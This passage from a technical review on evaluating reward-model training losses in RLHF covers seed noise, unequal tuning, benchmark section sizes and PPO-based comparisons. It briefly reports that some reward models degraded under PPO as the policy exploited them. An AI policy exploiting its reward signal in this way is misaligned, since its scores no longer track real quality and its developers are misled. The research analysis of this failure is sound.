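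### How a one-point gain can arise by chance

The last two rows of the table each compare two runs with the same listed settings, which presumably had different seeds. The gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 points suggest that scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, although two pairs give only a rough estimate. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a new loss that is exactly as good as the old one would still beat it by a point or more in about one comparison in six.

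Unequal tuning makes this worse. If a researcher tries nine settings for a new loss, reports the best, and runs the baseline once, the new loss will appear about one point better even if all ten runs have the same expected score.

A one-point difference on RewardBench 2 can also depend on very few prompts. The benchmark weights its six sections equally, and the section on precise instruction following has only 160 prompts, so ten more correct choices there raise the overall score by a point.

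The same noise affects the policies. The two matching Tulu-based reward models led to PPO scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and the two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. These gaps of 0.8 and 1.3 points are about as large as the full spread among the nine good reward models in the PPO experiment, so that experiment can't be used to rank those nine.

### Comparing losses by their policies

Few experiments from 2026 compare reward-model losses by the policies they produce. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) comes closest. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter reward models with several objectives and used them to optimize a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. A 13-billion-parameter gold model scored the policy's responses to 500 held-out prompts.

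Three of the objectives performed similarly in best-of-n: Bradley–Terry, a "hard" version of it (presumably with hard labels), and a Gaussian model that predicts both a score and its uncertainty. Under PPO, the hard and Gaussian models quickly degraded as the policy exploited them, while the paper's own method, which adds two anchors, remained stable. A best-of-n test alone would not have revealed the difference between the first three objectives. The result needs repeating with other policies and gold models, especially because it favors the researchers' own method.

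*VRM* (2026), which proposes another kind of reward model, compares KL divergence, a regression error and a ranking loss for one part of its training objective. All three led to very similar accuracy at a similar speed. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the choice of loss could still affect the quality of language models trained with the reward model.

A fair comparison of losses has to use the same starting model, data and training length for each. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each loss, with the same number of trials and on separate validation data. With five seeds for each loss and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.44 points, so the comparison can detect most true gains of a point or more.

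*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that judging a reward model by the policy trained with it is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the algorithm, the compute and other settings. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.48 without a KL penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. Their main experiment gives 0.61 for what appears to be the same no-penalty setting, so these correlations are uncertain.

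Comparing policies after a fixed number of PPO steps can also favor whichever reward model changes the policy fastest. In the ensemble experiments, policies changed more slowly under the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so the researchers doubled the number of steps to 6,000. Plotting the gold score against KL divergence for the whole run avoids the need to choose a single stopping point, and shows whether one loss leads to better responses for the same amount of change in the policy or only reaches the same quality in fewer steps.
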